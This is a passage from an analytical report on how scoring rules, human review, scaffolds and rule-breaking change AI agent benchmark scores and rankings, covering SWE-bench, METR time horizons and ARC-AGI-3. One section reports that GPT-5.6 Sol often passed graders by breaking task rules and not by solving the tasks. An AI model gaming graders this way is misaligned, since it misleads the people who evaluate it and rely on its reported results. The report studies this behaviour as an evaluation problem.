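Dividing by 0.68 gives the share of good patches only if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad ones, a 34% acceptance rate would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The evidence for a large gap is strong, but a 95% interval for the human rate runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap anywhere between about 16 and 30 points.

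Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so differences in taste don't explain the whole gap. METR also used a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. This reduced the uncorrected gap from 34.9 points to 23.8.

### When a failed test is a false alarm

In the main results, every patch that failed the tests is assumed to be one a maintainer would reject. Human review can therefore remove successes but never add any, so the uncorrected acceptance rate can't exceed the test score.

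METR checked the assumption on 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on one task, or 3.7%, and adjusting for this rate made little difference to the results. But one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random.

False alarms may be more common than this, because the flawed tasks OpenAI found in its audit of the benchmark were extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that fails a flawed task may have written a bad patch anyway. METR had too few failed patches to estimate a rate for each model, so it applied one rate to all five. Its adjustment therefore can't show whether false alarms affect the ranking.

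### Does human review change the order?

The correction for inconsistent maintainers divides every agent's acceptance rate by the same number, so it can't change the agents' ranking. The ranking by tests could still differ from the ranking by maintainers if maintainers reject more of one agent's passing patches than another's.

In an appendix, METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

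| Model | Passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |

The estimates reverse the order of three of the ten pairs. GPT-5 drops behind Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 drops behind 3.7 Sonnet. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, which plausibly explains its fall.

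All three reversals are uncertain. GPT-5 passed the tests on only one more task than Opus 4 and ten more than 3.7 Sonnet, and the ten-task lead is about one and a half standard errors. METR also describes the improvement in acceptance from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 as minimal, so the reversal of that pair may come from how the horizons were fitted.

Differences of a few minutes between time horizons may mean little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If this is also true of SWE-bench tasks, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its horizon from 2 minutes to 6.

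The evidence on progress over time is similarly weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were state of the art on release. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance rates can widen even if newer agents' passing patches are no worse. If maintainers always accepted 60% of passing patches, a rise in test scores from 30% to 65% would widen the gap from 12 percentage points to 26.

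### No chance to revise

Programmers rarely get everything right in the first version of a patch, so they usually revise it in response to a maintainer's comments before the project accepts it. METR's agents had one attempt and received no comments, while the human patches in the comparison were the final, accepted versions.

METR accepts this objection and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults, especially the stylistic ones. But the study shows that a test score of 60% doesn't mean a project could use 60% of the agent's patches as they stand. For a team that reviews everything anyway, a better measure would be the total time people and agents spend before a patch is accepted. An agent that responds well to comments might rank higher on that measure than on either of METR's.

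The five models in the study are also old; the newest is from September 2025. In some settings, though, newer models still show a gap between benchmark results and usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the six met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

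### Tests that are stricter than the task

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI once recommended, has 731 public tasks, and the best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

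OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- tests that enforce details the task description doesn't mention
- descriptions that leave out a requirement the agent couldn't reasonably infer
- descriptions that contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete patch can pass

In one task, the agent has to write out entries from a table of contents. The description includes an example with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

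The first three types cause valid patches to be rejected, and the fourth causes bad ones to be accepted. The fourth type was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and another fault was the most common choice for about 25%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, also finds faults of both kinds. It notes that the benchmark's lists of requirements often include details that no test checks, so a patch can ignore them and still pass.

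OpenAI's own figures show that models can pass some "broken" tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Many of these passes could be due to tests that check too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

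Tasks that an agent can pass from memory can distort the ranking by favouring models that saw the code in training. The audit doesn't show how much this changed any particular comparison. It also closely examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so any faults among the other 445 would raise the 30% figure.

### Measuring success in hours

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare because some benchmarks have harder tasks. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to measure an agent's ability in human working time. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

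METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

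p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of solving a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

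METR also publishes 80% horizons, and an agent can lead on the 50% horizon but trail on the 80% one. Suppose agent A has h = 10 hours and b = 1, while agent B has h = 8 hours and b = 2. A's chance of success under the formula falls to 80% for tasks of 2.5 hours, and B's does for tasks of 4 hours. A has the longer 50% horizon, but B is the better choice for someone who needs an 80% chance of success.

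The human task times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any one model's horizon.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

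Agents sometimes pass a task's grader by breaking the rules instead of solving the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs, has people check the suspicious ones, and normally counts confirmed cases as failures. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of rule-breaking than any other public model it had tested with its standard ReAct scaffold. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the rule-breaking runs.

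| Rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the rule-breaking runs removed all the data for several long tasks. Long tasks are needed to find where a capable agent begins to fail.

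The way rule-breaking is scored can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs at tasks that take people 20 hours, solving the task in three, failing in three and breaking the rules in four. Its success rate is 30% if rule-breaking counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. With b fixed at 1, the formula converts these rates to horizons of about 9, 20 and 47 hours.

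The way an evaluation scores runs in which the agent broke the rules affects what it measures. Counting these runs as failures measures how well the agent completes tasks within the rules, which is what a company needs to know if it can't use work done any other way. But this may underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would have succeeded in them as often as in its other runs at similar tasks, which overestimates the agent's ability if it breaks rules mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent can get past the grader, which is a poor measure of skill at software work.

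The first and last treatments give rough lower and upper bounds on what the agent could achieve if it always followed the rules, because each disputed run would then have ended in either success or failure. The range, from 11 hours to more than 270, is too wide to be of much use.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours) for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking runs count as failures, its horizon is 11.3 hours and it appears to trail Mythos Preview. It appears to lead if METR excludes those runs or counts them as successes.

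The data don't establish that the models' order reverses, even if both models' runs are taken at face value. When rule-breaking counts as failure, the two intervals overlap from 8.5 to 40 hours, so it is unclear which model is ahead. The other two comparisons also apply different rules to the two models. METR's standard method counts rule-breaking as failure, so Mythos Preview's figure would also rise if any of its runs had broken the rules and METR scored them more generously. A fair comparison would apply each scoring rule to both models.

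METR doesn't regard any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. All three depend on how many rule-breaking runs METR detected, and the wording of the prompts and task instructions may have affected how often the model broke the rules. The two larger figures also far exceed 16 hours, above which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. METR concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not alter its conclusions.

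Better rules for scoring rule-breaking runs would not solve the shortage of difficult tasks. METR (2026) tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. To distinguish between two models at this level, METR would need longer tasks with reliable human completion times, and instructions clear enough that a run's success doesn't depend on how a reviewer interprets the rules.

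## ARC-AGI-3: scoring by number of actions

Software tests don't measure how many steps an agent took to reach its final code. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short computer games, an agent's score for a level falls as it uses more moves. An agent can therefore finish more levels than another agent and still score lower. The scaffold also affects scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another under the same scoring formula.

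### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design of the benchmark in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. In one game, lp85, clicking on arrows rotates rings of tiles, and the player has to discover that certain tiles belong on certain markers.

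Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The official leaderboard uses another 55 that the foundation doesn't publish, and the remaining 55 are for its annual competition.

### From actions to a score

The current rule, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, has five steps:

1. Count the agent's actions on each level it finishes. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning and the use of other tools are free.
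2. Divide the human baseline by this count. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the group is even.
3. Square the ratio and cap the result at 1.15. An unfinished level scores 0.
4. Average the levels of each game, giving the first level a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so an agent that finishes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%.
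5. Average the scores of all the games.

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the agent scores 1% on the level. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports two runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished only the first level. Counting finished levels would make the runs equal, but the model scored 2.04% on the first game, which has seven levels, and 0.15% on the second, which has eight. In the first game it took 37 actions, and the formula implies a baseline of 28, since (28 ÷ 37)² ÷ 28 is 2.04%. In the second, the formula implies that it took about 4.3 times the baseline number of actions.

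To save money, the foundation stops an official run when the agent has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4%. But a stopped agent also earns nothing on the later levels. If it needed six times the baseline to understand the first level and then played as well as a person, the cut-off would deprive it of nearly the full score for the game.

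### Finishing slowly or stopping early

Suppose agent A finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as the baseline. Agent B finishes 30% of the levels, each in exactly the baseline number of actions. Without level weights, their scores are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels finished | 100% | 30% |
| Average ratio | 33% | 30% |
| Average squared ratio | 11% | 30% |

A leads by 70 points on completion and by 3 on the plain ratio, but B leads by 19 when the ratio is squared. With an exponent of p instead of 2, A would score (1/3)^p, which equals B's 30% when p is about 1.1. B therefore leads at any exponent above about 1.1, which is only slightly steeper than the plain ratio (p = 1).

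The official level weights can change the order again. If B finishes all the levels in 30% of the games, it still scores 30%. But if every game has ten levels and B finishes the first three of each, it scores 6/55, or 10.9%, just below A's 11.1%.

### The designers' reasons and the critics' objections

The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. An agent that tries moves blindly may eventually finish a level without understanding it, and its completion rate would be the same as if it had learned. Actions are also easier than computing time to compare between people and machines, and each action can carry a risk in the real world. The report argues for squaring the ratio because the plain ratio gives too much credit, with an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person still getting half. This supports a steeper penalty but not squaring in particular, since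 an exponent of 1.5 would also lower that agent's score, to 35%.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score on each level was capped at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. Critics objected that the second-best player isn't a typical person and that the square in the scoring formula made the models look worse than they were. They also objected that the foundation set these scores beside a human figure of 100%, which measured something else.

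The last complaint is well founded, because the 100% means that at least two people finished each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games.

The models scored so low, however, mainly because they left most levels unfinished, not because the ratio is squared. Because of the cut-off, the ratio on a finished level is at least one-fifth, so the plain ratio is at most five times its square. The best launch model in the April report, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Without the square it would have scored at most 2.5%, and even with full credit for every finished level it would have scored at most 12.5%.

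### The April 2026 revision

On April 14, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, which made a strict baseline partly a test of luck. It had also seen people beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score less than 100% for the game.

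A run on lp85 shows the effect of the new cap. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports how many actions Claude Opus 4.8 took on each of the eight levels with two scaffolds. It took 271 actions in total with one scaffold and 104 with the other, against a human baseline of 388. In the longer run, the model took more actions than the baseline on levels 4 and 5. With a cap of 100%, this run would score 91%, but with the new cap, the levels where it beat the baseline make up for those two and it scores 100%. The shorter run also scores 100%, so the formula gives both runs the same score even though one took 2.6 times as many actions.

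The foundation put the overall effect of the revision at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. In the April report, the launch models score 0.50% (Opus 4.6), 0.40% (Gemini), 0.20% (GPT-5.4) and 0.10% (Grok), so Opus rose from third place to first. The new rule can't be the only cause of these changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell, and a more generous baseline and a higher cap can't lower the score of a saved run. The runs, the settings or the games must have changed too. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that the foundation also released new versions of 15 public games on the same day, which makes public scores from before and after that date hard to compare.

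### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 unpublished games with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort.

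| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold (nearest $100) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
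| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Its best run still cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The official score doesn't reflect this difference in cost because the rule doesn't count reasoning.

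With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to explore far more than people, even in games it solved. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold.

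### Separating the scaffold from the scoring rule

Both of Astra's headline scores come from the same formula, so the 37-point gap between them reflects different play, but how the play differed can't be determined from the scores alone. A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it finished only part of each game with as many actions as people.

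The foundation's post doesn't give completion rates for the two scaffolds, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Across the public and unpublished games and all six effort settings, Astra finished the game with both scaffolds in 167 combinations of game and setting. If the foundation ran all 80 games at every setting, there were 480 combinations. Astra scored so high with the adapter that it must have finished nearly all the games, so it probably finished fewer than half with the standard scaffold. This suggests that the scaffold mainly affected whether Astra finished a game, and only secondarily how many moves it took.

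Other models show the same effect more directly. By July, no leading model had passed the first level of the game cd82 with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the study that included lp85, GPT-5.6 Terra finished an average of 1.1 levels per public game, out of an average of 7.3, with OpenAI's ordinary Codex software. It finished 3.5 with a scaffold that let it re-examine earlier screens, and 4.8 when it could also keep notes and write its own tools.

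*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports both official scores and unfinished levels for four versions of a Codex agent, which lets readers compare scoring rules on the same runs. One version had to describe each game's rules in words. Another had to write a program that simulated the game, and the other two had to do the same and meet further requirements. Each version played the 25 public games with two models at two effort settings.

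There are 24 pairs of versions that used the same model and effort setting. In three of them, the version with the higher official score finished fewer levels. With GPT-5.4 at the higher effort setting, for example, the version with the simulation scored 44.7% and finished 110 of the 183 levels, while the other scored 40.7% and finished 112. These reversals might not recur in new runs, because the versions differed by only two to four levels and each agent played each game only once. The square may not be the cause of the reversals either, because the official score also gives later levels more weight.

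Ranking by total actions can give a third order. In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels at two effort settings, taking 7,758 actions at the higher setting and 8,347 at the lower. Both totals are less than half the human total of 17,135. The higher setting took fewer actions but scored slightly lower, 98.8% against 99.0%, because saving actions on a level already at the cap doesn't raise the score, while a few slow levels still lower it. *VISTA* (2026), the paper on the scaffold that let Terra re-examine earlier screens, reports total actions beside the official score to distinguish runs with the same score.

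### Newer results, and which scaffold to use

By November, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard scaffold. The models played differently with each scaffold, so the scoring rule didn't cause this reversal.

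The foundation now publishes scores from both the standard scaffold and the adapter. The standard scaffold shows how models compare when given the same minimal interface. Adapter scores are more informative for developers who will use the provider's own memory features. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as the settings and cost are reported clearly. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark.

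Early tests support this distinction. Researchers at Duke University developed a scaffold on three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games by running Claude Opus 5 in its own agent system, but for the same reason, this result is weak evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar games.

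Several models now score above 97% with an adapter, so those scores are of little use for ranking them. Scores with the standard scaffold still distinguish the models. The foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

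## When rankings survive a change of scoring rule

Changing the scoring rule often leaves agents in nearly the same order, even when it changes their scores a lot. On one legal benchmark, five agents succeeded on 0.17% of runs when only perfect runs counted, and averaged 29.27% when partial credit was given. The agents ranked in almost the same order under both rules.

### Three rules for the same checks

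Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, assembled 923,158 evaluation records from 30 agent benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, the records include the result of every check on a run. This allowed the researchers to score the same runs in three ways:

- **All-pass.** A run succeeds only if it passes every check.
- **Partial credit.** A run's score is the share of checks it passes.
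- **Half or more.** A run succeeds if it passes at least half of the checks.

| Benchmark | Agents | All-pass | Partial credit | Half or more | Spearman correlation, all-pass and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 0.975 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

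All-pass scores on the legal benchmark are so low because each task has between 23 and 194 checks. An agent that passed each of 50 independent checks 95% of the time would pass all 50 on only 8% of its runs.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places an agent moves. If two neighbours swap, each moves one place, which adds 2 to the sum. With five agents, one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The legal benchmark's 0.975 therefore means that two agents tied under one of the rules and that no pair reversed. But each agent attempted each of the 1,000 tasks only once, so a success rate of 0.17% amounts to at most eight successes for all five agents together. One or two different results could have changed the all-pass ranking.

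The perfect correlation on tau2-bench is partly automatic. The corpus has 558 checks for 375 tasks, so at least 192 tasks have a single check, and all three rules give the same mark on those. TheAgentCompany is a better test because it has more agents, but with 18 agents, swapping two agents with adjacent ranks lowers the correlation by only 0.002. Seven such swaps, each of a separate pair, would produce the published 0.986. Krsteski and colleagues caution that the correlations describe only these runs.

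### Varying the formula

Designers of three other benchmarks tested whether their rankings depended on details of their own formulas. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, evaluated agents that answer financial questions using data tools. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested agents that analyse factory data and must decide at each stage whether the evidence justifies going on. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, scored research reports for breadth and depth. (This is a different Huang from the author of the leaderboard study.)

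| Benchmark | Agents | Variations tested | Largest change in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinTrace | 13 | 12 other ways to combine nine metrics | 1 pair out of 78 |
| FinTrace | 13 | A different LLM judge | 2 pairs out of 78 |
| DMAIC-Bench | 13 | 10 other formulas using several components | One agent moved 2 places |
| DMAIC-Bench | 13 | Accuracy of decisions alone | At least one agent moved 3 places |
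| DRBench Pro | 16 | 8 changes to the formula's parameters | 6 pairs out of 120 |

FinTrace's overall score is the plain average of its nine metrics. Cao and colleagues left out each metric in turn, rebalanced the metric groups in two ways, and replaced the average with the median. The same three models stayed in the top three throughout. With the second judge, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped second and third place.

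DMAIC-Bench scores an agent by multiplying an average of four components by two penalties. GPT-6 Astra stayed first under all 11 alternative scoring rules that Peng and colleagues tried, which included ignoring a penalty and using only an agent's worst component.

The six reversals on DRBench Pro were in the depth rankings, while the breadth rankings never had more than one. In at most two of the six, the agents were more than half a percentage point apart under both versions of the formula.

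### A lead of 0.001 points

The ranking in a 2025 competition was much less stable. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams improved agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. Among the 11 ranked teams, third place scored 51.864 and fourth place scored 51.863.

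A team's final score was 40% planning and 60% execution. For each track, the organisers added 0.6 times the score on public tasks, 0.3 times the score on hidden tasks, and 0.1 times a measure of semantic match. The task scores ran from 0 to 100, but the match measure ran from 0 to 1, so it had a hundredth of its intended influence. Correcting the scale would swap the first and second teams, and the third and fourth.

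Each set of tasks had only 11 scenarios, so one more success on the hidden planning tasks, which had the smallest weight, would have added 0.4 × 0.3 × 9.09 = 1.09 points to a team's final score. That is nearly five times the 0.227-point gap between first and second place. The published scores also imply that the third- and fourth-placed teams had equal task scores, 51.818 after weighting, so the third-placed team's lead of 0.001 came entirely from the match measure and rounding.

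Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the match measure, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. That percentage depends on which combinations they included, but the organisers had no strong reason to think the winner was better than the runner-up.

### What makes a ranking stable

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why a small set of tasks can predict agents' ranking better than their scores. The same reasoning applies to a change of scoring rule. Suppose each agent's new score is

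new score = α × old score + β + ε,

where α and β are the same for every agent, α is positive, and ε is the part of the change peculiar to one agent. For agents A and B, the difference between the new scores is

α × (old difference) + (ε for A − ε for B).

The shared shift, β, cancels out, so a reversal has to come from the ε terms, which must outweigh α times the old lead.

A large lead is hard to reverse. FinTrace's overall scores range from 0.412 to 0.788, and the pair that swapped when the researchers rebalanced the metrics or used the median differed by only 0.004.

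The ε terms tend to be small when both rules use the same evidence. Dropping some of the evidence can change the winner even when reweighting it does not. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates research reports, Claude stayed first under five ways of weighting two groups of criteria, but GLM came first when only one group counted. In *DSAEval* (2026), which compares 13 data-science agents, the leader changed only when the score depended on code alone. The reversals described earlier, on tau-bench and between safe text and safe actions, also came from rules that used different parts of the record.

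Two scoring rules can rank agents differently even when they use the same evidence, if the agents fail in different ways. DRBench Pro calculates breadth and depth from the same verdicts on each report, but in the published scores the two measures order 26 of the 120 pairs of agents differently. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research ranks third on depth and eleventh on breadth, because it follows some lines of research a long way and neglects others. On SWE-fficiency, the harmonic mean and the count of fast patches ranked agents differently because some agents had a few extremely slow results.

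The ε terms can also be large when an intervention directly changes something that only one of the rules rewards. Cao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate good examples of tool use. Its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but its answer quality slipped from 2.00 to 1.93 on a five-point scale. The share of runs it ended without an answer rose from 32.1% to 43.9%.

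An instruction had a similar effect on DMAIC-Bench, where Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% on the 248 where it should have continued. The average of the two rates rose from 52.5% to 73%, while accuracy across all 300 decisions fell from about 72% to 69%, because continuing was correct in most of them. The overall loss is too small to be reliable, but the two opposite changes are well supported.

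### The cases side by side

In the table, "reversal" means the order changed on the same runs, unless the last column mentions new answers. "Unresolved" means the evidence is too weak to establish the order on new tasks.

| Comparison | Rules or conditions | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tau-bench | Final database or tool calls | Reversal, with unknown leads | Different evidence |
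| Eight models on SWE-fficiency | Harmonic mean or number of tasks faster than the reference | Reversal of 11 pairs, some unresolved | A few very slow results |
| Kaggle submissions | Above the median or gold medal | Change in level | Stricter threshold |
| Customer-service agents | With or without safety gates | Unresolved difference | Too few affected runs |
| Two web agents | Experts or an LLM judge | Reversal, unresolved | Close agents |
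| GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Safe text or safe actions | Reversal | Different evidence |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on sycophancy | With or without answer options | Reversal, unresolved | Few items and new answers |
| Coding agents with instruction files | Time or cost | Difference between studies | Different tasks and files |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4.1 Nano | Success or cost per success | Reversal | Different evidence |
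| Search agent before and after reinforcement learning | One attempt or 64 | Reversal, unresolved | Small differences |
| Agents' software patches | Tests or maintainers | Change in level, order unresolved | Stricter standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Rule-breaking as failure or success | Change in level | Disputed runs on long tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Two scaffolds, same rule | Change in level | Different behaviour |
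| Five agents on legal work | All-pass or partial credit | Change in level | Same evidence |
| FinTrace, DMAIC-Bench and DRBench Pro | Modest changes to each formula | A few reversals, mostly unresolved | Same evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra with permission to stop | Equal weight for each type of decision or for each decision | Reversal, unresolved | Opposite effects on two types of decision |
| Third and fourth place at CODS 2025 | Original or corrected scale | Reversal, unresolved | Almost equal scores |

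The clearest reversals in ranking occurred between scoring rules that used different evidence. Most other reversals involved agents with similar scores or small effects, where the original order was also uncertain.

### How much the correlations prove

A correlation over a whole leaderboard mostly reflects pairs of agents that are easy to rank. Of DRBench Pro's 120 pairs, only 15 are neighbours in the ranking. A company choosing an agent usually compares a few near the top, and on depth the agents in second to fifth place are within 0.7 points of one another. Huang found on other leaderboards that close ranks often don't justify naming a winner. A correlation of 0.98 is a good reason to trust the broad order, but it is little help in choosing between agents this close.

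Averaging over many tasks makes agent rankings more stable than individual marks. In *DSAEval*, two LLM judges scored 8,314 outputs, and their marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.813. When each judge's marks were averaged by agent, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.945. The judges still ordered six of the 78 pairs of agents differently.

The choice of variations is a more serious weakness, because a benchmark's designers often test its stability themselves. All 12 of FinTrace's alternative formulas use at least eight of the nine metrics. Ranking by step efficiency alone would put Qwen-3.5-9B, which is last overall, first with a perfect score. It used few steps because it made few tool calls, most of them wrong. Nobody would choose an agent by that metric alone, but the example shows that a ranking that is stable under mild changes may not be stable under every rule a designer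 might use.

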